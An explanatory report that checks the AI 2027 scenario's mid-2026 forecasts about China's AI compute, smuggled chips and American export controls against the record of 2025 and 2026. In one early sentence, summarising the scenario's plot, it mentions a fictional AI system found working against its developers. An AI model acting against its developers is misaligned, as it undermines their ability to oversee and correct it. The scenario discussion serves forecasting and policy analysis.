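# AI 2027's predictions about China and chip export controls, checked against 2025 and 2026

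## What AI 2027 says about China and how to check it

*AI 2027* is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published it online on 3 April 2025. It runs from mid-2025 to 2030, with a month-by month account of 2027, when AI systems overtake people at AI research in the scenario. One chapter, "Mid 2026: China Wakes Up", forecasts how many AI chips China would have under American export controls, how far its best models would trail the American ones, and what its government would do about both. The chapter's date has now passed, and most of its figures are specific enough to compare with events.

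Five people wrote the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was previously a governance researcher at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student, specialized in forecasting chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' drafts to make them readable.

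*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, which stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. Over 2027 OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research itself, and in the autumn its staff find signs that their newest system is working against them. The argument for continuing anyway is that DeepCent is only two months behind. Much of the plot therefore depends on the forecast about China, since OpenBrain could stop and investigate if its rival were two years behind.

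On the website for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project calls the scenario its "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". In November 2025, it added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with medians somewhat later. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians for April 2025 as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

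Lifland said in August 2026, on AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026), that he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, including government involvement. They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually improbable. It is therefore fair to mark the scenario down if China has no national AI project at all, but petty to do so because no datacenter was built next to one named power plant.

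The China chapter also falls within the period, through 2026, for which AI 2027 calls its forecast "substantially more grounded than what follows". The forecast for 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. Those trends support the chip numbers better than the political predictions, because nobody can extrapolate a Chinese leader's change of mind from a trend.

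### Chips, H100-equivalents and the American controls

AI compute is processing capacity on chips good enough to train or run large AI models. Because these chips vary widely in performance, forecasters measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of counting chips. One H100e is the peak processing performance of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was the industry standard in 2024.

In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement behind the scenario's chip numbers, Dean (2025) converts chips to H100e using total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, and a chip with half that TPP counts as half an H100e. Dean counts a chip as AI-relevant only if its TPP is at least 4,000 and its performance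 density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip, is at least 4. He describes these chips as at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Running a trained model also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and a large training run depends on the links between chips. A cluster of weaker chips can therefore match an H100 cluster by this measure but perform worse in use. AI 2027 allows for this in its story, where DeepCent struggles with a mixture of lower-quality chips, many of which cannot run Nvidia's software.

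Dean projected a worldwide stock of 18M H100e at the end of 2025, 40M at the end of 2026 and 100M at the end of 2027. He got the growth rate of about 2.25 times a year by multiplying two trends: chips become about 1.35 times as efficient each year, and chip production grows about 1.65 times. Dean expected two late steps in manufacturing to limit output: the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that every leading AI chip needs. He divided the stock among owners based on company spending, and also among users because much of the capacity is rented.

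China's part of that stock depends on American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods abroad. In October 2022 it brought the strongest AI chips and the tools for making them under such controls where China was concerned. The rules reach chips from Taiwan too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of the world's best AI chips, relies on equipment from the United States and its allies, which gives Washington a hold over its customers. (Kokotajlo had foreseen sweeping chip controls in a scenario he wrote in 2021, though he put them in mid-2024, as Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.)

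Nvidia responded to the first rules with the A800 and H800, cut-down chips that stayed within the limits. BIS extended the rules to cover those chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then made the H20, which was cut down further. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list of controlled items. On the day *AI 2027* was published, Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a licence.

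"Why America Wins", a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project, describes the chip export controls as weak. It says that China got a substantial number of chips through legal loopholes and smuggling, and puts BIS's entire budget at only $200 million. It estimates that the controls still raised the cost of compute for Chinese companies by around 60%.

### The claims for mid-2026

The chapter opens with a China short of chips, then turns to politics. The General Secretary of the Communist Party, until now suspicious of software companies, commits fully to AI and sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research. Companies begin to share what they know. Over the following year the best researchers are to merge into a collective under DeepCent's lead, and a secure site, the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), goes up at the Tianwan nuclear power plant to hold a new mega-datacenter. Some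 in the Party discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. The claims that can be checked are these:

| Subject | Forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues | Due |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of the world's AI compute | about 12% | mid-2026 |
| AI compute in China | 3M H100e, up from 1.5M a year earlier | mid-2026 |
| Chips made in China | about three years behind the American-Taiwanese frontier | mid-2026 |
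| DeepCent's models | about six months behind OpenBrain's best | mid-2026 |
| China's compute working for the DeepCent-led collective | almost 50% | mid-2026 |
| New chips going to the CDZ | over 80%, rising to 90% or more | mid-2026, then end of 2026 |

Several of these are softer, or harder, than they look in a table.

AI 2027 forecasts that China's stock of compute would double in one year, which is only about enough to keep its share of the world stock Dean projects. Interpolating between his year-end figures gives a world stock of about 12.4M H100e in mid-2025 and about 27M in mid-2026, so a constant 12% share would grow from 1.5M to 3.2M.

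The six-month lag also needs a reference point. In a note on the lag, AI 2027 discusses DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and was competitive with a model OpenAI had released only the month before. AI 2027 judges the true gap to be wider than a month, because OpenAI probably had a model as strong as R1 internally well before its own launch. A lag measured between public releases can therefore understate the lag AI 2027 describes. The scenario also puts OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it, so DeepCent, at six months, is in the middle of their range.

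The "almost 50%" refers to companies that cooperate only loosely at first. According to another note, the companies in the collective begin by exchanging only ideas and continue their own work. By the end of 2026, they share model weights (the trained parameters that make up a finished model) and split tasks among each other's datacenters. The CDZ has its electricity in place by mid-2026 but is at least a year away from having the chips to use it. If the forecast had come true, observers should by now be able to see a policy, a site with a great deal of power, and most new chips on their way there.

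AI 2027 also says where the additional 1.5M H100e would come from. The last column, calculated from its numbers, shows the strength it assumes for each chip.

| Source of supply, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | about 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2M | 800,000 | 0.4 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 and B20 | about 1M | 250,000 | 0.25 |

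Huawei supplies more than half of the new compute, although the chapter mentions smuggling first. Huawei's chips were not wholly Chinese, because according to "Why America Wins" they relied at the time on wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) from TSMC. Legal purchases supply only a sixth of the new compute. Smuggling accounts for 2% of the chips but 30% of the compute, so a modest error in the estimate of how many top-end machines are smuggled would change the total considerably.

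Two of the conversion rates are open to question. Dean rates the B200, an earlier chip of the same Nvidia generation, at 2.5 times an H100, and a GB300 carries two such processors. At that rate, 60,000 GB300s would come to 300,000 H100e, a third less than the forecast's figure. The legal imports average almost exactly a quarter of an H100 each, which is Dean's minimum for AI compute, so the weaker chips among them would not count under his own definition. Neither point changes the 3M figure by much, but both matter when comparing the forecast with other estimates of smuggling or H20 sales, which may well use different rates.

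### From a country's chips to one project's compute

The forecast hangs together through a short chain of reasoning. The authors treat compute as the thing that decides the race, and what counts for them is the compute that a single project can use, which has three factors:

*project compute = world stock × national share × concentration*

Concentration is the fraction of a country's AI compute that works for one AI project. Export controls affect the second factor by limiting how many chips a country can get. Centralization increases the third, concentration. In the scenario, Beijing responds to the controls by centralizing, since a government that cannot get more chips can still give one project more of the chips it has.

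If 3M H100e is 12% of the world's compute in mid-2026, the world has 25M H100e, and the collective's share is 25M × 12% × 50%, or 1.5M. Dean puts the leading American company's average for 2026 at 4M.

The chain shows its full effect in the chapter for August 2027. There China has 10% of the world's compute, OpenBrain alone has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. Dean's world stock for that period is 80M H100e. American companies then hold 56M and China 8M, a ratio of seven to one. But OpenBrain has only two sevenths of the American total, about 29%, while the authors write that almost all of China's compute now works for DeepCent:

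*OpenBrain: 80M × 70% × 29% ≈ 16M H100e*

*DeepCent: 80M × 10% × 100% = 8M H100e*

In AI 2027, the ratio between the two leading projects is two to one because China has concentrated its chips. If they had stayed as scattered as America's, DeepCent would have had about 2.3M and the ratio would still have been seven to one.

AI 2027 is not quite consistent here. According to a note to the same chapter, 60% of China's compute is inside the CDZ and DeepCent uses another 15% outside it. That makes 75%, which is hardly "almost all", and it leaves DeepCent with 6M H100e and OpenBrain with 2.7 times as much. Elsewhere, the chapter gives DeepCent the full 10% of world compute. With either figure, the Chinese project stays in contention only because of the third factor. If China kept 12% of the world's compute but never merged its labs, the first claim in the table would be correct, but the reasoning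 built on it would still lose its main support.

Stronger American controls also arrive only in August 2027, when the White House, alarmed by the speed of OpenBrain's progress, tightens the restrictions on chips. AI 2027 predicts that the gap will widen as a result. Before then, the scenario has no significant change in the rules in either direction. Dean assumes that the controls "stay poorly enforced", and "Why America Wins" lists continued poor enforcement among its assumptions. The forecast for 2025 and 2026 therefore includes a prediction that Washington would neither stop chips from leaking to China nor significantly loosen the controls, and either change would refute it.

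### Which share, and share of what

Anyone who wants to test the 12% first has to choose among the authors' own figures.

| Where it appears | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | about 12% |
| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | 10% |
| *Compute Forecast*, use in late 2024 | 14% |
| *Compute Forecast*, use at the end of 2027 | around 13% |
| "Why America Wins", 2024 through 2027 | about 15% |

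The estimates differ partly because of rounding and partly because they count different things. To reach 14%, Dean starts with the 9% of the world's compute that four large Chinese companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) own. He then adds half of another 9% that belongs to the "rest of the world", because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese firms probably rent it or smuggle it onward. His figure therefore estimates the share of compute that Chinese companies use, including in datacenters in Malaysia, whereas the scenario's 3M H100e covers only chips "in China".

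The documents also differ on how much of its compute China concentrates. "Why America Wins" puts two thirds of it, 10 of China's 15 percentage points, into one national effort. Dean has 90% of a 13% share going to AGI development by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's short summary on the scenario's website gives the CDZ itself 10% of the world's compute under the heading 2026, although in the full text the CDZ is still waiting for most of its chips that year.

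The fairest target for mid-2026 is AI 2027's own figure of 12%, and estimates from 10% to 15% would be consistent with it. Independent estimates are comparable only if they also count chips located in China. Evidence for such estimates has improved since 2025. For example, the research group Epoch AI now keeps an open database of AI chip imports, listed on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, that combines customs records with data on domestic production.

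### Four verdicts

A claim has held if the record up to 6 December 2026 agrees with it. An event must have happened by the date given for it. A number must fall within the range of the best independent estimates, or close enough that AI 2027's conclusion would not change.

A claim has partly held if its direction was right but its size, timing or mechanism was wrong. Totals and mechanisms get separate verdicts because China could reach 3M H100e with twice the legal imports and half the smuggling that AI 2027 predicts. The total would then be right even though AI 2027's account of how export controls work was wrong.

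A claim has failed if the record contradicts it, or if its date has passed and there is no public trace of an event that should have left one. The second test covers only events that should leave traces because China's government does not announce everything. Companies could exchange algorithmic ideas in secret for a long time, but a site that receives four fifths of a country's new AI chips and has power for the world's largest cluster would be much harder to hide from satellites, suppliers and the companies that did not get those chips.

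The other predictions cannot be tested yet, either because the evidence needed is not public or because the predicted date has not arrived. For example, AI 2027 places the theft of OpenBrain's model weights by Chinese spies in February 2027.

The authors have graded their own predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 12 February 2026) covers only the scenario's first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the quantities they had forecast was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The paper barely mentions China. DeepCent appears only in a passage quoted from the scenario, and their comment on that passage is about how much AI helps with coding and research.

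In a timelines update of 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project calls the mid-2026 section on China "more of a miss". As far as it could tell, the Chinese government had not begun to take AI as seriously as the scenario predicted. It judged the six-month lag "basically right" and the 12% compute share still reasonable, but said that it didn't have a good sense of how much compute China has and that its members were not China experts. It did not grade the prediction for DeepCent's compute budget because it lacked data. It also did not examine where China's chips come from, the state of Chinese chipmaking or the assumption about American policy, so even the favourable grades rest on fairly little evidence.

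The same update puts the real pace of AI progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, and one could argue that the claims about China deserve the same extension. At 75%, the figure Kokotajlo uses, the fifteen months from publication to the middle of 2026 become twenty and end in early December 2026. At 70%, they end in mid-January 2027. The extension makes sense for the political claims, because the approach of AGI prompts the Party to act in the scenario, but even for those claims it has nearly run out. It makes less sense for chip output, smuggling or American licensing, which don't depend on the progress of AI models.

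## Legal sales of American AI chips to China

In AI 2027, Chinese companies buy about a million weak chips, equivalent to 250,000 H100s, between mid-2025 and mid-2026, as American law allows. In practice, a legal sale needs permission from two governments. BIS must grant an export licence, unless the chip is too weak to need one, and Chinese authorities must let the chip through customs and let the buyer use it. Kokotajlo and colleagues modeled only the American permission. In their scenario, China is short of chips and buys whatever it can get, and Chinese officials don't block any imports.

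That was a fair simplification in early April 2025. Beijing had done little to obstruct Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April. At $12,000 to $15,000 each, that is 300,000 to 380,000 chips in three months. Although some buyers were probably stockpiling ahead of a ban, a million chips a year was a reasonable extrapolation, but it was out of date within a week.

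### Washington blocks the H20, then asks for a share

On 9 April 2025, six days after the scenario appeared, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April and warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and components it could no longer use.

Until then the H20 had been legal because BIS restricted chips by their processing performance. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a study of American AI policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, lists the H20 among the chips below the threshold. Its TPP is about 2,370, or 0.15 H100e, but its memory is faster than an H100's. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith says this makes the H20 useful for deploying AI at scale, and he considers the April block a step in the right direction. A million H20s would add only 150,000 H100e to China's total but much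 more than that to its capacity to serve users. The new requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its connections to other chips.

A month later the Trump administration dropped a different set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into tiers. According to Rhodium Group, each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, at a TPP of 15,800 each, and a country that aligned its own controls with America's could get up to twice as many. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. This changed little for direct sales to China, which had their own restrictions, but it removed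 a limit on chip imports by the countries where Chinese companies rent computing.

The H20 block lasted about three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had assured the company that it would receive licences. Nine days later the White House published an AI Action Plan that, as Feith points out, called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China.

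The payment's legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later that month that it had received some licences, but that the government had not put the 15% into any regulation. There was little revenue to share. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to late October 2025 were about $50 million, roughly 1% of their spring level. AMD's MI308 sales to China were higher, at $390 million in the last quarter of the year.

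### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced in a post that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. He wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America," according to ArcaMax. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The H200 dates from 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Blackwell chips stayed off limits. But the H200 is much more powerful than the H20. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so it counts as one H100e, or almost seven H20s. Its memory is also faster than either chip's, at 4.8 terabytes per second in Dean's table of Nvidia chips. Huawei plans to release a comparable chip, the Ascend 960, only at the end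 of 2027, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

BIS wrote the policy into its regulations on 13 January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would deny such exports to China, but it would now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls under both limits, while Blackwell's B200 exceeds them, with about 2.5 times an H100's performance and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

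Applications to export chips under the limits must still be reviewed. The rule also caps a seller's shipments of a chip to China at half of its shipments of that chip to American customers, measured in processing performance. The seller must show that American buyers have enough supply and that production for China will not take manufacturing capacity from them. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes two further conditions from the BIS press release. The Chinese purchaser must have export compliance procedures, including customer screening, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

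The testing requirement also gave the government a lawful way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to import the China-bound chips into the United States only because of the tests. The government may tax imports, and on 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, which applies to H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China.

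The conditions are easier to check before export than afterward. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes them as difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. A laboratory in the United States can confirm what a chip does, but it cannot determine who will be using the chip a year later.

On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would require licences for such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would shift final control over the strongest chips to Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, sponsored the bill, and fifteen other Republicans joined him. David Sacks, the White House adviser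 on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post that called it a handicap on Trump's dealings with China.

### Who received licences

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the applications covered 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips for China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them, about a quarter.

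The approvals date from December 2025 through May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters article, names four of the buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved, December 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All other buyers | about 607,000 |
| Total | 879,000 |

All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it alleges are backed by the Chinese military. Reuters reported in May that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also says that some of Nvidia's requests relied on what the committee considers possible fronts for chip smuggling.

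Press accounts suggest that BIS reviewers were not strict, despite an approval rate of one in four. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Two of them said that Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports over the objections of other departments, according to Stanciuc.

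The sources are anonymous, but the account fits with others from the same month. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite security concerns among cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. Trump had meanwhile started to favour tighter rules. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that he approved new curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times, most recently after a confrontation in the Oval Office, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled. In November 2026, the president apparently wanted stricter controls than Lutnick, whose department writes them.

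### Beijing's side of the sale

The Chinese government began discouraging purchases of American chips within weeks of China regaining access to the H20. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator told the largest technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

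In the autumn of 2025 Beijing also reportedly told state-funded datacenter projects to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel their orders for them. The instruction reserved part of the market for Huawei and its domestic competitors, which were also receiving subsidies.

The H200 was harder for China to refuse, because no Chinese company made a chip as good for training. But in January 2026, just after the American rule took effect, Chinese customs officers were holding H200s at the border. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* describes buyers who had to choose between illegally imported H200s at a higher price and weaker domestic chips.

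The two governments also set conflicting conditions, so no buyer could obey both. According to the newsletter AI Central, the American licences required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to limit their Nvidia purchases to operations abroad. AI Central also reports that Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. A month earlier, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Huang had said that Nvidia had its Chinese approvals and was restarting production of the chip.

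By July, American licences covered more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). That month, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to give Chinese chips priority for inference, the running of finished models. The Information first reported this, and Reuters repeats it in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). The split makes sense for a government that wants both good models and a chip industry, because the H200 and Nvidia's mature software help most with training, while inference can run on weaker chips and gives Huawei large, steady demand.

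ByteDance and Tencent received the first shipments in August, under import licences that Beijing issued case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. (The committee's records give Tencent 150,000.)

The Institute for Security and Technology had described this strategy in February, months before those shipments. It pointed out that Beijing could keep American technology from spreading widely by approving imports selectively or making them conditional on buying domestic chips.

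### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Most of the H200s that Nvidia made for China seem not to have reached the mainland. About 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved bulk imports.

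The location may have a legal explanation. The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export controls since 2020, but the city has its own customs border with the mainland. Chips in a Hong Kong warehouse are therefore already in China under American rules, though Beijing still treats them as outside the mainland.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang's resignation the week before, gave investors this figure and said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the products and had left them out of its guidance. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

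Nvidia's reported sales are hard to reconcile with the stockpile figure. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 96,000 H200s, which is about right for several companies with 10,000 each and some more on the way. But 600,000 H200s would cost at least $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or Nvidia booked the sales in another quarter or to buyers outside China. The stockpile figure may also be too high. The sales are the better basis for estimating what Chinese companies received, because Nvidia has legal duties to its investors, while the stockpile figure comes from two anonymous people.

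### The forecast against the record

The table below puts both governments' decisions next to the sales that resulted.

| Period | American permission | Chinese permission | Legal sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 9 April 2025 | H20 needs no licence | Few obstacles | $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April |
| April to July 2025 | H20 blocked | Few obstacles | Almost none |
| August to December 2025 | H20 licensed, for 15% of revenue | Officials discourage purchases | About $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, and some AMD chips |
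| January to July 2026 | H200 licensed case by case | Customs holds the chips | No H200 revenue by April, negligible deliveries by July |
| August to October 2026 | H200 licensed case by case | Small batches for training | $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in the quarter to 25 October |
| November 2026 | Licences in force, new curbs in dispute | No bulk imports | Nvidia stops shipping |

From April 2025 until August 2026, the US and Chinese governments never both allowed substantial sales at the same time. That period includes the entire year in which AI 2027 expected China to import a million chips legally. Sales of $50 million amount to about 4,000 H20s, or 600 H100e. AMD's $390 million in sales probably covered a few tens of thousands of chips. Even with generous allowances for the other quarters, legal imports were a small fraction of the 250,000 H100e in the forecast, so the forecast was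 wrong.

If the forecast's deadline is extended to early December 2026, on the argument that AI progress has been slower than in the scenario, the autumn's Hopper sales also count. They add 60,000 to 96,000 H100e, which probably still leaves the total at under half.

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a different committee from Mast's, found that China "lawfully procures large volumes of advanced AI chips." This seems to contradict the sales record, since H200 sales in China were still at zero that month. The finding presumably includes the H20s that Chinese companies bought before the block, or purchases for their datacenters abroad.

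The other premise, that China takes every chip it can get, looks correct for Chinese companies. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card counted as one H20, the order would come to 450,000 H100e, almost twice the legal imports in the forecast. But the cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing stopped purchases of a similar product in 2025.

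AI 2027 wrongly predicts that China's leadership will respond to a chip shortage by putting everything it can get into one project. Instead, if the Reuters figure is right, the leadership left 600,000 good chips in storage while Chinese companies paid triple prices. Those chips equal a fifth of the compute the scenario gives China in mid-2026. Beijing acted as if it had time to build its own chip industry. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within a year or two could hardly have risked the delay.

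AI 2027 predicted that American export controls would stay loose until August 2027. This was arguably roughly right, as the controls were still loose at the end of 2026. BIS leadership reportedly hurried approvals, and by then Chinese companies could get licences for a chip almost seven times as powerful as the one they could buy when the scenario came out in April 2025.

But the forecast also depends on US export policy staying the same, and the policy changed several times. Washington blocked the H20, allowed it again for a fee, then allowed the H200 for a larger one. In November 2026 it was moving back toward restriction, with a new rule on remote access and the curbs that Lutnick delayed. The H200 decision contradicts the forecast most clearly, because the scenario includes no significant loosening of the controls. If all 879,000 chips that BIS approved by May 2026 were H200s, the licences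 covered three and a half times the legal imports in the forecast.

AI 2027 underestimated what Washington would allow China to buy and did not predict that Beijing would decline the offer. For China's total compute, these errors partly cancel out, more by luck than foresight. That could change quickly, because legal imports would go from far below the forecast to more than twice the forecast if Beijing released the chips held in Hong Kong.

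### The argument over selling

Lutnick argued for selling in a July 2025 television interview, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. AI developers write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and the more they write, the harder it is for them to switch. If Nvidia serves the Chinese market, Huawei loses revenue and the users it needs to improve its own chips, and Washington keeps a supply that it can threaten to cut off. Huang argued on commercial grounds, saying that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero and that the controls had let Chinese competitors take the market.

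The Institute for Progress answers that this is wrong about both supply and demand. It says Huawei cannot take over the market, at home or abroad, because controls on chipmaking equipment prevent it from producing enough AI chips. It adds that American sales would not deprive Huawei of customers, since Beijing can create artificial demand for Chinese chips, for example by keeping foreign ones out of critical infrastructure. The events of 2026 support the point about demand, because Beijing rationed a chip that Washington had offered and Chinese companies badly wanted.

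Those who favour selling can fairly reply that nobody properly tried their policy. Washington blocked the H20, then allowed it again, and a cabinet secretary said on television that the aim was to get China addicted to American technology. Beijing's campaign against the H20 began about two weeks later. A steadier supplier might have met less resistance, though probably not much less, because Beijing wanted to do without American chips long before the H20 block.

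The case against selling is that chips are the one thing China cannot quickly make for itself, so selling H200s gives away the main American advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, very generously, that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. At a hearing in January 2026, Mast said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, the Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race."

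Defenders of the January rule can reply that it still restricts sales, since Blackwell chips remain off limits and the volume cap keeps China's purchases of any model to half of America's. How much this protects the American lead depends on how many licences BIS grants. AI 2027 has China at 3M H100e out of 25M in mid-2026. Adding 879,000 H200s to both figures would raise China's share from 12% to about 15%, a real gain but far too small to overtake the United States. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million chips in the applications, and all were H200s, the share would have reached about 23%. The danger that Mast describes therefore comes less from the rule as BIS has applied it than from how easily the same officials could approve more.

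Nvidia also cannot make enough chips for its existing customers. The Institute for Progress notes that Huang estimated in March 2026 that Nvidia would sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest generations through 2027, and that he added "we are going to be short". Under the rule, reviewers are supposed to deny exports that would divert supply from American customers, but a chip made for China still uses memory and packaging capacity that other chips need. The stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong is the worst result from either point of view, because those chips do nothing to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and nobody in America can use them.

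After a year and a half with almost no legal supply, the price of an H200 server in China had tripled, and servers with Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company can legally import, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan each. This is rough evidence that withholding chips did not quickly end Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia. Some of the increase must come from the general surge in demand for computing power, but buyers who had switched to Huawei would not be paying such prices.

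## Smuggled chips and rented computing abroad

The Blackwell servers on sale in China were brought there in violation of American export law. In AI 2027, smuggling accounts for 450,000 of the 1.5M H100e that China adds between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Chinese companies can also use chips they cannot buy by renting them in data centers abroad. This was generally lawful until November 2026, so there are no court cases about it and very few figures.

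### How controlled chips get to China

Most of Nvidia's AI chips reach customers inside servers, which other manufacturers build. A smuggling chain starts when a company outside China orders such servers and tells the seller it will use them itself. The buyer may be a shell company that exists only to place orders, or a real cloud business. It passes the servers to brokers, who send them on to Hong Kong or the mainland. American law forbids this without a licence, wherever the broker is. Chinese law doesn't forbid the final sale, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out, so resellers in China can advertise fairly openly. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 of them on online marketplaces.

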